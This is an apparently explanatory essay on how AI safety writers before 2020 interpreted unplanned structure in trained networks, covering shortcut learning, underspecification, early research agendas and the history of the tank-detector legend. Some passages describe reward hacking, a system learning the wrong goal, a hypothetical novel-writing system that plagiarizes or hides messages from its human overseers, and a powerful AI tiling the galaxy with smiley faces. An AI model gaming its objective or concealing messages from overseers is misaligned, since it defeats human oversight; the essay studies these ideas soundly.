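# How safety researchers before 2020 read unexpected discoveries inside neural networks

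## What trained networks contain, and who wrote about AI safety before 2020

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers chosen by a training procedure rather than a programmer. Programmers choose the task, the data and the general layout, but they have to find out after training what the network responds to in its inputs and how it gets from input to answer.

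Before 2020, researchers found many surprises in trained networks. Some classifiers relied on accidental features of their training pictures, as in an old, often retold story about a tank detector that had learned to detect something other than tanks. Some systems picked up social prejudice from their data. OpenAI trained a network only to predict the next character of product reviews, and it turned out to contain a single unit, the "sentiment neuron", that tracked whether the review was favourable.

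Several groups of researchers wrote about such discoveries as they came out. It is easy to misjudge whether any of them concluded that designers cannot know in advance what a trained system will contain or be able to do. Because safety researchers now put a lot of work into capability elicitation, the problem of getting a model to show everything it can do, readers may see that concern in older papers that didn't express it.

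### Training and the held-out test

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, describe the standard procedure. Suppose engineers want a program that tells pictures of houses from pictures of cars, people and pets. They collect a large number of pictures and label each one. The network turns a picture into a score for every category, and an error measure gives the distance between those scores and the label. In between sit the weights, adjustable numbers that work like knobs; a typical system of the time had hundreds of millions. For each weight $w$ the procedure computes how fast the error $E$ would rise if the weight went up a little, then nudges the weight the other way:

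$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. It does this over and over, on small batches of examples, until the average error stops falling. The engineers then measure performance on a test set, pictures they held out of training. Usually they split one collection at random, so the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures.

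The error measure in this loop depends only on the network's scores and the labels, so two networks that give the same scores on every picture have the same error, even if they compute those scores differently. LeCun and his co-authors saw this as an advantage. They wrote that the key aspect of deep learning is that human engineers do not design the layers of features, since designing features by hand had taken so much skill and labour.

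*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a fitting procedure can leave open, using a small example without a neural network. A simple model of an epidemic has two unknowns, a transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine that difference but not either number on its own. Two made-up pairs of values, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.4$ with $D = 5$, both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and so fit the early data equally well. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15%. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it started.

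They then did something similar with real networks, training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same code. They changed only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The copies scored 75.9% on pictures held out of training, give or take 0.11 points. But in every application the team tried, from vision to medical records, models with nearly equal held-out scores performed differently on tests of other conditions.

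### An accidental cue that wins the test

Ties are not the only trouble. Sometimes the wrong solution scores higher than the right one, as an invented example with round numbers shows.

A fruit company wants a classifier that sorts apples into sound and bruised. Half the apples in its pictures are bruised. Brown patches on the skin give the right answer 90% of the time, since some bruises do not show. Tray colour gives the right answer 98% of the time, because the workers who prepared the pictures mostly put bruised apples on blue trays and sound ones on white trays. On a held-out test of 1,000 pictures, a network that relies on skin gets 900 right and one that relies on tray colour gets 980, so the company picks the second. In the packing shed, the apples arrive on whatever tray is free. Tray colour is now unrelated to bruising, so the chosen network's accuracy falls to 50%, while the rejected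 network would still have got 90%.

Training need not limit the damage by blending the two cues. If the cues make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 11.6% of the pictures, and the tray is right in about 84% of those disagreements. The most accurate rule on this data therefore follows the tray every time, and skin affects only how confident the network is.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned position. It did well on held-out pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. Geirhos and colleagues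 point out that the difference between the intended rule and the learned one is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". They add in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut because it applies the same detectors all over the picture, so designers do know some things beforehand about what a network will not learn.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure, which differ in what a designer could have foreseen. In the apple shed, training consistently favors the accidental cue, so retraining would produce much the same defect each time, and someone who knew about the trays could have predicted it. When several solutions fit the data equally well, the random seed may determine which one a given copy learns. Even with complete knowledge of the data, the company would have to test that copy to find out.

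Both papers appeared in 2020, just after the discoveries they organize. They are useful for definitions but less useful as evidence of what people thought in 2016.

### Terms

"Learned structure" means anything inside a trained network that training produced and no designer wrote. Four of the terms below name kinds of learned structure, but distribution shift describes the data, not the network.

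| Term | The question that settles it | In the apple shed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Does the network's internal activity track this property of the input? | Brown patches, if some unit responds to them |
| Shortcut | Does the cue predict the right answer in the training and test data but fail under other conditions? | Tray colour |
| Learned social bias | Has the system acquired from its data an association with a social group, or a difference in error rates between groups? | None, since the pictures show only fruit |
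| Emergent feature | Does the network have a feature for a concept that nobody labelled or requested? | A unit that responds to leaves |
| Distribution shift | Do the data in use differ from the data in training? | Apples arriving on random trays |

The answer to several of these questions can be yes for the same discovery. Tray colour, for example, is a feature that nobody labelled, and it is also a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues treat an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men as both a social bias and a shortcut, but they say that only some problems of unfairness work this way. If a system learns from managers who prefer men, and the managers go on preferring men, an applicant's sex keeps predicting their decisions. The system discriminates, but no change in the data exposes the cue, so a search for shortcuts would miss it.

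In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) discuss distribution shift. They say it is unrealistic to assume that test cases in the real world will resemble training cases, and observe that the best systems tend to do worse outside the lab. The same three researchers had described the held-out test six years earlier without such a warning.

### The groups of writers

The researchers who commented on these discoveries fall into roughly four groups.

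Machine-learning researchers in medicine and other safety-critical fields built or examined models for specific tasks, such as reading X-rays. They worried that a model that scored well on archived data might do worse on new patients.

Fairness researchers looked for discrimination in systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, contrast this tradition with safety research. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to social and technical systems that encode and spread old inequities. A safety researcher could therefore see a design error in the same biased classifier that an ethics researcher sees as an accurate copy of an unjust society.

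Interpretability researchers study what the units inside trained networks respond to. An influential group of them formed around *Distill*, an online journal devoted to clear explanation, and worked at Google Brain (Google's deep-learning team) or OpenAI.

Writers on long-term AI risk worried that people might lose control of AI systems far more capable than any that existed. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit; at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley; and on the safety teams of OpenAI and DeepMind. Much of their discussion took place on two websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and never became papers.

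Very few people worked on AI safety before 2020. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that MIRI was the largest research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between a half and one and a half. Spending across the field was about $6.6 million that year, up from $1.75 million in 2014. In 2018 there were still only dozens of full-time safety researchers, while about 8,500 people attended NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

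The small number of safety researchers matters most when interpreting a lack of comment on a discovery. According to AI Impacts, MIRI's 2014 research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, so MIRI's silence about an oddity in an image classifier may mean only that nobody there was looking at image classifiers. The head count also leaves out people who worked on transparency or verification for reasons other than long-term risk, which would exclude a good part of the interpretability group.

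Observers at the time saw a split, mainly between people concerned with present harms and people concerned with advanced future systems. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes an earlier description of "two seemingly separate communities" and reports some hostility between them. People concerned with present harms thought the fears about future systems were overblown and a distraction, while some people concerned with future systems thought those problems mattered far more than any nearer ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the divide was exaggerated. They say it treats how advanced a system is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are as a single distinction, when a researcher can combine these in any way. They mostly studied the longer-term effects of fairly near-term systems, so they fit neither camp.

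Hard numbers on the separation between safety and ethics research exist only for 2020 onward, though the separation probably began earlier. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links stayed within safety or within ethics. But 51% of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so many people touched on both subjects.

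A few people belonged to two groups, most clearly Chris Olah. The host of 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* introduced him in 2021 as having spent four years at Google Brain building tools for looking inside networks, led OpenAI's interpretability team and helped found *Distill*. Olah also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that turned worries about advanced AI into five technical problems, including distribution shift. In the interview he says that theorising about safety in advance easily leads people astray and that he would rather find out what is going on inside the systems. This differs greatly from MIRI's approach in 2014. However, he said it in 2021, and people's accounts of their own motives get neater with time.

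### The Alignment Newsletter

In April 2018 Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at CHAI, began sending out the Alignment Newsletter, a mostly weekly digest of new papers and posts that provides a dated record of his reactions. The introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?* describes the newsletter as what he is best known for. It ran until at least July 2022, the date of issue 173, which is covered in the latest episode listed for the audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks joined as writers in the autumn of 2018. Hendrycks, who worked on making image classifiers robust, is another person who belonged to two groups.

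The newsletter is useful because many entries summarize a paper and then separately give a named writer's opinion. A reader can distinguish the paper's findings from what a safety researcher thought they meant, and can date that opinion almost to the week.

The Alignment Newsletter still mostly reflects one man's view. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah (2021) says that he wrote most of the content and chose articles partly by how far they agreed with his own understanding of alignment. He thought other researchers would probably have picked quite a different set, especially of academic papers. He had become more selective over time, so the issues from 2018 and 2019 cover a wider range of articles. His views were also less settled then, and he doubted that in August 2019 he would have endorsed what he would have said a year before. He had decided at the start to avoid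 strong criticism of individual papers, so the lack of an objection in an early issue is little evidence that he agreed with a paper.

Shah's newsletter had 889 subscribers after a year and 2,443 after three, more than the number of researchers in the field. Two safety writers who interpreted a paper the same way in 2019 may both have got that interpretation from him.

Its most serious limitation is that it starts in April 2018, when the sentiment neuron was already a year old and the tank story was decades old. Evidence of how safety writers interpreted those cases when they were new has to come from the papers, talks and forum posts of the time.

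## The argument that a trained system's contents cannot be foreseen

The unforeseen-contents claim is that designers cannot list in advance what a trained system will have learned. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Training selects for performance on the data.
2. Many different internal solutions perform about equally well there.
3. Designers choose none of these solutions directly.
4. Tests sample only some of the conditions that the system will meet.

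If all four hold, it seems to follow that designers cannot write the list.

Parts of this argument are old. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses disagree about a murder. As D'Amour (2021) explains the effect in *Revisiting Rashomon*, many models can fit the same data equally well while processing it in substantially different ways, which is premise 2. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives a nearly complete version of the argument by comparing AI development to industrial chemistry. Engineers control the ingredients and can predict the final error, but unlike chemists they do not know the exact properties of the product beforehand. Because this version dates from 2025, it is not evidence of what anyone thought in 2016.

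### How well the premises hold

Premise 1 leaves something out, because a fitting procedure may also favour simple solutions, even at some cost in performance. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues take the mathematics from Sumio Watanabe's work on Bayesian learning, which spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights instead of picking one. After $n$ examples, a solution $u$ and its close neighbours get a share of the probability roughly proportional to

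$$e^{-n\,\ell(u)} \; n^{-\lambda(u)}$$

where $\ell(u)$ is the average error per example and $\lambda(u)$ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a crude solution has 0.01 more error than the intended one but a complexity 50 lower. With 10,000 examples the crude solution is more probable by a factor of about $e^{360}$. With 100,000 examples the intended one leads by about $e^{424}$. Engineers do not actually train networks this way, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues only hypothesize that ordinary training behaves similarly.

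If they are right, designers can predict that the network will probably learn the simplest cue that works. But in the apple shed the simplest cue is tray colour, and a designer who has never noticed the trays will not predict that the network will learn it.

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. On the usual test they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to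 66%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies used syntax, while the worst used something close to a bag of words, a record of which words occur without their order. The copies therefore differed in how they solved the task, though they behaved much alike on five of the six main categories of sentence in McCoy and colleagues' full test.

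*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), however, argues that networks are converging. As vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar, and Huh and colleagues suspect that all of them are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. If so, premise 2 gets weaker with every generation of models.

The evidence for convergence is disputed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that similarity scores rise with a network's size for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. After they corrected for this, each item's nearest neighbours still became more similar across models as the models grew, but the trend in the overall layout largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove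 the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question. Some of the similarity does not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612.

Even full convergence would make a network's contents only partly foreseeable. Designers could predict what the next network would contain from what researchers had found in earlier ones, but someone would have to examine the inside of those earlier networks first. Two networks could also match in nearly every respect while only one of them relied on the trays.

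Premise 3 is true only if "directly" is read narrowly. Designers choose the architecture, and a convolutional network cannot learn some position cues, as Geirhos and colleagues noted. Designers can also train many models and choose among them, as *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin and colleagues, 2024) recommends. The paper defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given type that perform about as well as the best one, and notes that these models can differ greatly in complexity and fairness. On this view premise 2 is good news, because some of the many good models are likely to be simple enough to read.

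Rudin's proposal is a good answer when someone can survey the set of models. For deep networks, D'Amour and colleagues found it hard to specify which models belong to the set, and they say that retraining copies, as they did, does not explore it exhaustively. Choosing among models also requires knowing which property to look for. A company that compares 50 apple classifiers for fairness or simplicity may still pick one that classifies apples by their trays.

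The usual objection to premise 4 is that large and varied data will remove accidental cues. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested training on several kinds of data in the hope that a model that handles all of them will also handle a new one, which one of its authors had seen work in speech recognition. D'Amour and colleagues tested something similar. Besides ResNet-50, they examined 30 copies of a larger image classifier, all starting from a network that Google had trained on far more pictures. The larger model averaged 55.5% accuracy on heavily pixelated pictures, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50, so the extra scale helped a great deal. But accuracy still varied between the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test, 0.8 on pixelated pictures and 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

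Designers can test under more conditions, which works when they suspect the right problem. The sentence pairs that exposed the BERT copies came from a test built around three rules of thumb that its makers correctly thought such models were likely to learn. One was that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The test's makers had therefore foreseen this shortcut, although nobody could have said which copies would rely on it.

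The version of the argument worth defending is that designers cannot give a complete list of a trained system's contents before looking, though they can rule out some and guess others. The premises do not imply that inspection after training must fail, but inspection has its own difficulties. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, hypothesize that a network may hold one concept as several separate pieces, each active in different contexts. An inspector who found one piece could easily assume there were no others.

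### From contents to abilities

The unforeseen-abilities claim is that a trained system may be able to do things its designers neither intended nor know of. This does not follow from the four premises. The apple network, for example, contains something unplanned, but it can only sort apples, and it does that worse than the company believes.

The missing premise is that some of what a system learned for its own task is enough for another task, and that someone can use it for that task without adding the ability themselves. Suppose the apple network has a unit that responds to leaves. An engineer could separate apples with leaves from apples without by setting a threshold on that unit, so the company would have owned a leaf detector without knowing it. If the engineer instead retrained the whole network on 100,000 pictures of tulips, it might learn to grade tulips, but the ability would have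 come from the new training.

No sharp line separates these two cases, and a sceptic can always say that the engineer put the ability in. The same dispute affects the elicitation gap, which is the difference between the best performance anyone could get from a model and the best anyone has observed so far.

The extra premise is also more plausible for some systems than for others. The apple network outputs only two scores, so nobody will discover its leaf detector without examining the network's internals. But a user of a network that outputs text might discover an ability by typing an odd request.

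Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues write that both the "properties and capabilities" of trained systems are unknown in advance, and give as one reason that many solutions fit the data. This explains unknown properties better than unknown capabilities, because different solutions can share a capability, just as different methods of sorting apples all sort apples. They do not address this difference.

### Five other lessons from the same discovery

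Someone who finds an unplanned cue in a network need not conclude anything about whether people can foresee what a network will learn. One could draw at least five other lessons from the apple shed, each of which suggests a different next step.

| Lesson | In the apple shed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The data were bad | Workers put bruised apples on blue trays | Photograph the apples again on mixed trays |
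| The system is fragile under distribution shift | Accuracy falls to 50% when the trays change | Test under new conditions, and have the network flag unfamiliar pictures |
| The objective was wrong | The company rewarded agreement with the labels, which tray colour could supply | Add a penalty if the answer changes when someone recolours the tray |
| The system may learn the wrong goal or concept | The network learned "on a blue tray" instead of "bruised" | Find out which concept it learned, or have it ask when two concepts disagree |
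| The method is more powerful than expected | The network found a pattern that the company had missed | Look for other patterns that people have missed |

A wrong objective is easy to confuse with a wrong concept. Amodei and colleagues call an objective wrong if maximizing it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A network can learn a wrong concept even with a good objective, because its training examples don't distinguish that concept from the intended one. The theory of learned optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, concerns this second kind of failure.

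A person can accept any of the five lessons and still think that designers could have known. Someone who blames the data, for example, may believe that a careful employee would have spotted the trays. The lesson about power is closest to the claim about unforeseen abilities, but it may only mean expecting more of the next network.

### When a text counts as drawing a lesson

A text counts as a contemporary reading only if it dates from before 2020, names the case, and states the inference itself. Without these conditions, it would be easy to credit an old paper with a conclusion that became common only later.

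McCoy and colleagues first posted their paper in November 2019 and revised it a year later, so a sentence from the revision counts as pre-2020 evidence only if it was already in the first version.

In *Concrete Problems* (2016), Amodei and colleagues describe an evolutionary search that was supposed to produce an electronic circuit that kept time, but instead produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. They cite this as an unexpected but formally correct solution. They group it with other examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a gap between the stated objective and the intended one, and infer that reward hacking may be "a deep and general problem". They took the case as evidence that objectives go wrong. (The circuit was not a neural network, but the same logic applies.) A reader today may notice that the circuit had also acquired an ability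 nobody planned, radio reception. Amodei and colleagues do not remark on that, so the passage does not state the claim that a trained system's abilities cannot be foreseen.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues retell the tank story, in a version where the network sorted American from Soviet tanks by the brightness of the pictures. They use it to introduce cases where the training data do not settle the right answer, which is premise 2 applied to a named case before 2020. But they also write that it is "to be expected" that a classifier will find very simple boundaries such as brightness, which suggests they thought the contents were foreseeable, at least in kind. Expecting some simple cue is different from knowing which one, so the passage could still count as a forerunner of the argument. However, they do not say that designers could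 not have known, and they ask for a classifier that notices the lack of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and asks a person. The passage is evidence of the lessons about bad data and wrong concepts, but falls short as evidence of the claim that a trained system's contents cannot be foreseen.

### The research agendas of 2015 and 2016

Three agendas set out what safety research should work on in these years, and all of them came before OpenAI's sentiment neuron.

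The first, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), had already appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It cites no discovery inside a trained network. Its main example is the textbook case of a robot vacuum cleaner that, told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt out and cleans it up again.

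Russell and colleagues point out that a guarantee of the form "if the environment satisfies $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies $\psi$" can hold and still be useless, either because $\phi$ is false in the real world (the lesson about fragility) or because $\psi$ was the wrong requirement (the lesson about wrong objectives). For the longer term, they add the lesson about concepts and call for research on "unexpected generalization", including how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations.

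They come closest to arguing that a trained system's contents cannot be foreseen when they discuss verification, the attempt to prove that a system meets its requirements. Designers know the environment only partly, so they let the system learn, which makes it harder to prove anything about the system. But this passage concerns gaps in the designers' knowledge of the environment, not in their knowledge of the system.

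*Concrete Problems* draws more on real systems. It sorts accidents by whether the designers chose a wrong objective, found it impractical to check the system often enough, or had poor data or an inadequate model. It therefore draws lessons about objectives, data and fragility. Besides the radio, it cites game-playing agents that win by exploiting glitches, adversarial examples, and speech recognizers that some of its authors had trained. The recognizers, trained on clean speech, did very badly on noisy speech and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

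Amodei and colleagues argue that designers cannot list every accident a system might cause, but they do not make this argument about the contents of a network. A cleaning robot might break a vase, and designers can penalize that, but they may not be able to name everything else it could damage. They say that writing safety rules by hand works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. The paper mentions transparency, the study of what complicated systems are doing, in one line of a closing list of related problems, next to privacy and fairness. That is surprisingly little, given how much of his career Olah, a coauthor, spent looking inside networks.

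Taylor and colleagues worked at MIRI, whose announcement, *New paper* (2016), came out in July, a month after *Concrete Problems*. They draw the lessons about data, concepts and objectives. They pair the tank story with one from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had photographed different kinds of bugs on different days. The bubbles in the microscope slides changed size from day to day, and a classifier used their size to tell the bugs apart remarkably well.

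One remedy researchers discussed is "Knows What It Knows" learning, in which the system keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and answers only when all of them agree. If it holds both "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness", the two give different answers for a bright picture of an American tank, so the system asks a person. Its answers are guaranteed to be correct only if the correct hypothesis is in the set, and efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. The remedy therefore assumes that someone has already listed the relevant possibilities, which is part of what the unforeseen-contents claim denies.

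Their strongest doubt is about goals. They find it hard to see, even in principle, how anyone could become confident that a system is learning our true goals rather than similar ones that diverge in cases nobody has yet discovered. This warning that a system may learn the wrong goal is very close to the claim that its contents cannot be foreseen, but they don't support it with a discovered case.

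The three agendas barely discuss unplanned abilities. Russell and colleagues quote an earlier panel of AI researchers that wanted better ways to understand "the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", and they discuss machines that might improve themselves. Amodei and colleagues devote no passage to the subject. Taylor and colleagues write that learning systems find solutions their programmers would not have thought of, and call this "a feature, not a bug", though it also helps a system find loopholes. The surprise there is in how a system pursues the objective it was given, rather than in its doing a different task.

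Taylor and colleagues come closer to this argument in a discussion of oversight. They imagine a system that writes novels, and might plagiarize, submitting a report with each novel to help a human judge it. They then ask what form the report should take if the system can plagiarize, hide messages in its output, and commit "some third offence that we did not consider". They thereby accept that overseers may not know everything a system can do. In response, they propose research into what kinds of report would be open-ended enough and how to train a system to write informative ones. They do not suggest testing the system to find out what the third offence is.

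## The story of the tank detector

According to the usual story, the US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set and tested it on the other half. It got every test picture right. Then the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, and it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

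*Magical Categories* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gives this version of the story. Yudkowsky wrote that he had seen the story in several places but had never found an original source. It probably never happened, but in this form it is a clear example of a shortcut.

### The Philco project and Fredkin's question

Engineers did build a tank recognizer in the early 1960s. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) describes the work of Laveen Kanal, Neil Randall and Thomas Harley at the Philco Corporation. They used film of Army tank manoeuvres in New York State, taken from a U2 spy plane. Their apparatus enhanced the edges in a small patch of film, converted it to a grid of ones and zeros, and divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks. A statistical test classified each block as containing part of a tank or not, and the picture's score was the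 number of positive blocks.

The engineers fitted these tests on 50 pictures with tanks and 50 without, then tried the system on another 50 of each. Every picture with a tank scored at least 11, and every picture without one scored 7 or less. The task was fairly easy because the tanks were already isolated in the photographs and all in the same position.

Kanal and Randall's paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference in Los Angeles in August 1964. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that the tank story came from him. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, he had heard a talk on training a "random net" to detect tanks. He recalled standing up and saying that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without from a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he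 did not mention anyone checking this.

If this was the Philco system, he was probably wrong. To find edges, Philco used an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point $I$ in a picture with its neighbours. Adding the same amount of light $c$ everywhere changes nothing:

$$\nabla^2 (I + c) = \nabla^2 I$$

A Philco report from 1962 already noted that this step removes absolute brightness. It does not remove every trace of the weather, because sunshine also sharpens the edges of shadows. The good test scores do not show whether the detector relied on the weather, because the test pictures came from the same manoeuvres as the training pictures.

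Fredkin may also have heard a different talk. Philco's engineers laid out their network deliberately, which does not sound like a "random net", and other groups were working on the same problem. O'Connor (2022) found in *Undercover Algorithm* that the US government's photo-interpretation centre secretly tried to develop the Perceptron, an early neural network, into a target recognizer from 1963 to 1966. A declassified report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), describes a learning program that its engineers tested on tanks against background. These projects make it less certain that the story began with Philco, but they are not evidence that any network confused tanks with weather.

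### How the story spread

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, did the most to put the story into print. He and his brother Stuart called it a "legend" when they told it in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). He repeated it almost word for word in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Dreyfus left out the word "legend" in the book and presented the story as fact. Neither the paper nor the book cites a source.

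People were already telling the story before then. In a 2012 commentary, the philosopher Colin Allen remembered hearing it more than 25 years earlier. Another man recalled a version from 1984 with pigeons instead of the network.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected more than twenty versions of the tank story, which differ in nearly every detail. The sources include a computing lecture at Rice University, an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, a recorded talk by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and a beginner's guide by Blay Whitby.

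| Version | What the network had to tell apart | What it learned | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunny (tanks) or cloudy | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Glossy photographs or fuzzy spy pictures | Robot tanks fired at nothing or at everything |
| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds or clear sky | A further set of pictures |
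| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Cloudy (tanks) or sunny | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Two rolls of film, developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Scenes with and without tanks | The angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | It detected a tank completely hidden behind a dune |

Branwen argues that the story is an urban legend. Any citations given go back no further than recent sources such as Dreyfus. The tellers attribute the story to unnamed people at a respected institution, it has a neat moral, and even writers who doubt it repeat it. He thinks it began with Fredkin's question, which the speakers could not answer on the spot. In his account, the possible flaw became an actual one as people retold the story, and later tellers invented a failed demonstration to complete it. Philco's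 engineers did not publish a rebuttal because the Army had classified their final reports.

The secrecy could also have hidden a real failure. But Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify it, though he was not a neutral witness. The contradictions between versions are weaker evidence against the story than they seem, since people garble true stories too. It is harder to explain why, in half a century, nobody has said they were there when the detector failed.

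The photograph counts in one version of the story seem to come from the real project. Fraser (1998), a programmer's web page, describes 200 photographs, half with tanks and half without, with half of each kind held back for testing. Philco used the same numbers. Dreyfus gave none, so they may have reached Fraser by word of mouth, although they are round enough to be a coincidence.

Minsky also told a similar story. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell the sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one group had whole notes in a bottom corner of the page where the other had quarter notes. His friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using this difference. Minsky's account was first-hand, though he gave it decades later.

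### What Dreyfus and the textbooks concluded

Dreyfus and Dreyfus took the story to be about common sense. A task such as "continue this sequence" has many correct answers, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is reasonable. A network that sorts woods by their shadows has generalized well by a standard different from ours. They concluded that a network would generalize as we do only if it resembled the human brain in size, structure, starting connections and even socialization.

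This is the lesson that a system may learn the wrong concept, combined with a very demanding remedy that the story does not support. Photographing tanks in all weathers would have removed the cue without giving the network any upbringing. The Dreyfuses could reply that another accidental cue would then replace it, and that only common sense rules out all such cues. That argument is stronger, but it needs more than one example.

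Others took the story as a lesson about bad data. In a 1994 chemistry tutorial, Royston Goodacre and colleagues used it to urge readers to choose representative training examples.

Some teachers went further. The Rice lecturer told students that "you never know what features they're actually training on", and Fraser wrote that nobody could really analyse a trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. Both passages count as contemporary statements of the unforeseen-contents claim, and both teachers also doubted that inspecting a network after training would help. But they were explaining neural networks to beginners, not writing about AI safety, and their only evidence was a legend.

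### Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

Yudkowsky also used the story in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. He was criticizing a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, if it became powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

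In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email that June, he had also complained that Yudkowsky was relying on specific examples, such as primitive neural networks, instead of demonstrating a general problem. Hibbard regarded the tank network as a "failure of intelligence" that a better system would not repeat.

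Yudkowsky (2006) replied by email that it was a "failure of friendliness". Any network can detect differences between pictures, but which pictures belong together depends on what the person labelling them had in mind, and the pictures don't record that. He asked Hibbard to imagine that the researchers had wanted a weather detector, used the same photographs and labels, and ended up with a tank detector. They would have thought that network stupid too. He wrote that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way with the same examples.

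That last claim holds if the network has been trained only on the labelled photographs. A network already trained on a lot of material about armies might infer that armies care more about tanks than about weather, but this would still be a guess, because the photographs fit both answers.

*Magical Categories* supports the point with a count. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible pictures. A concept, in the sense of a rule for sorting pictures, answers yes or no for each of them, which makes

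$$2^{\,2^{65{,}536}}$$

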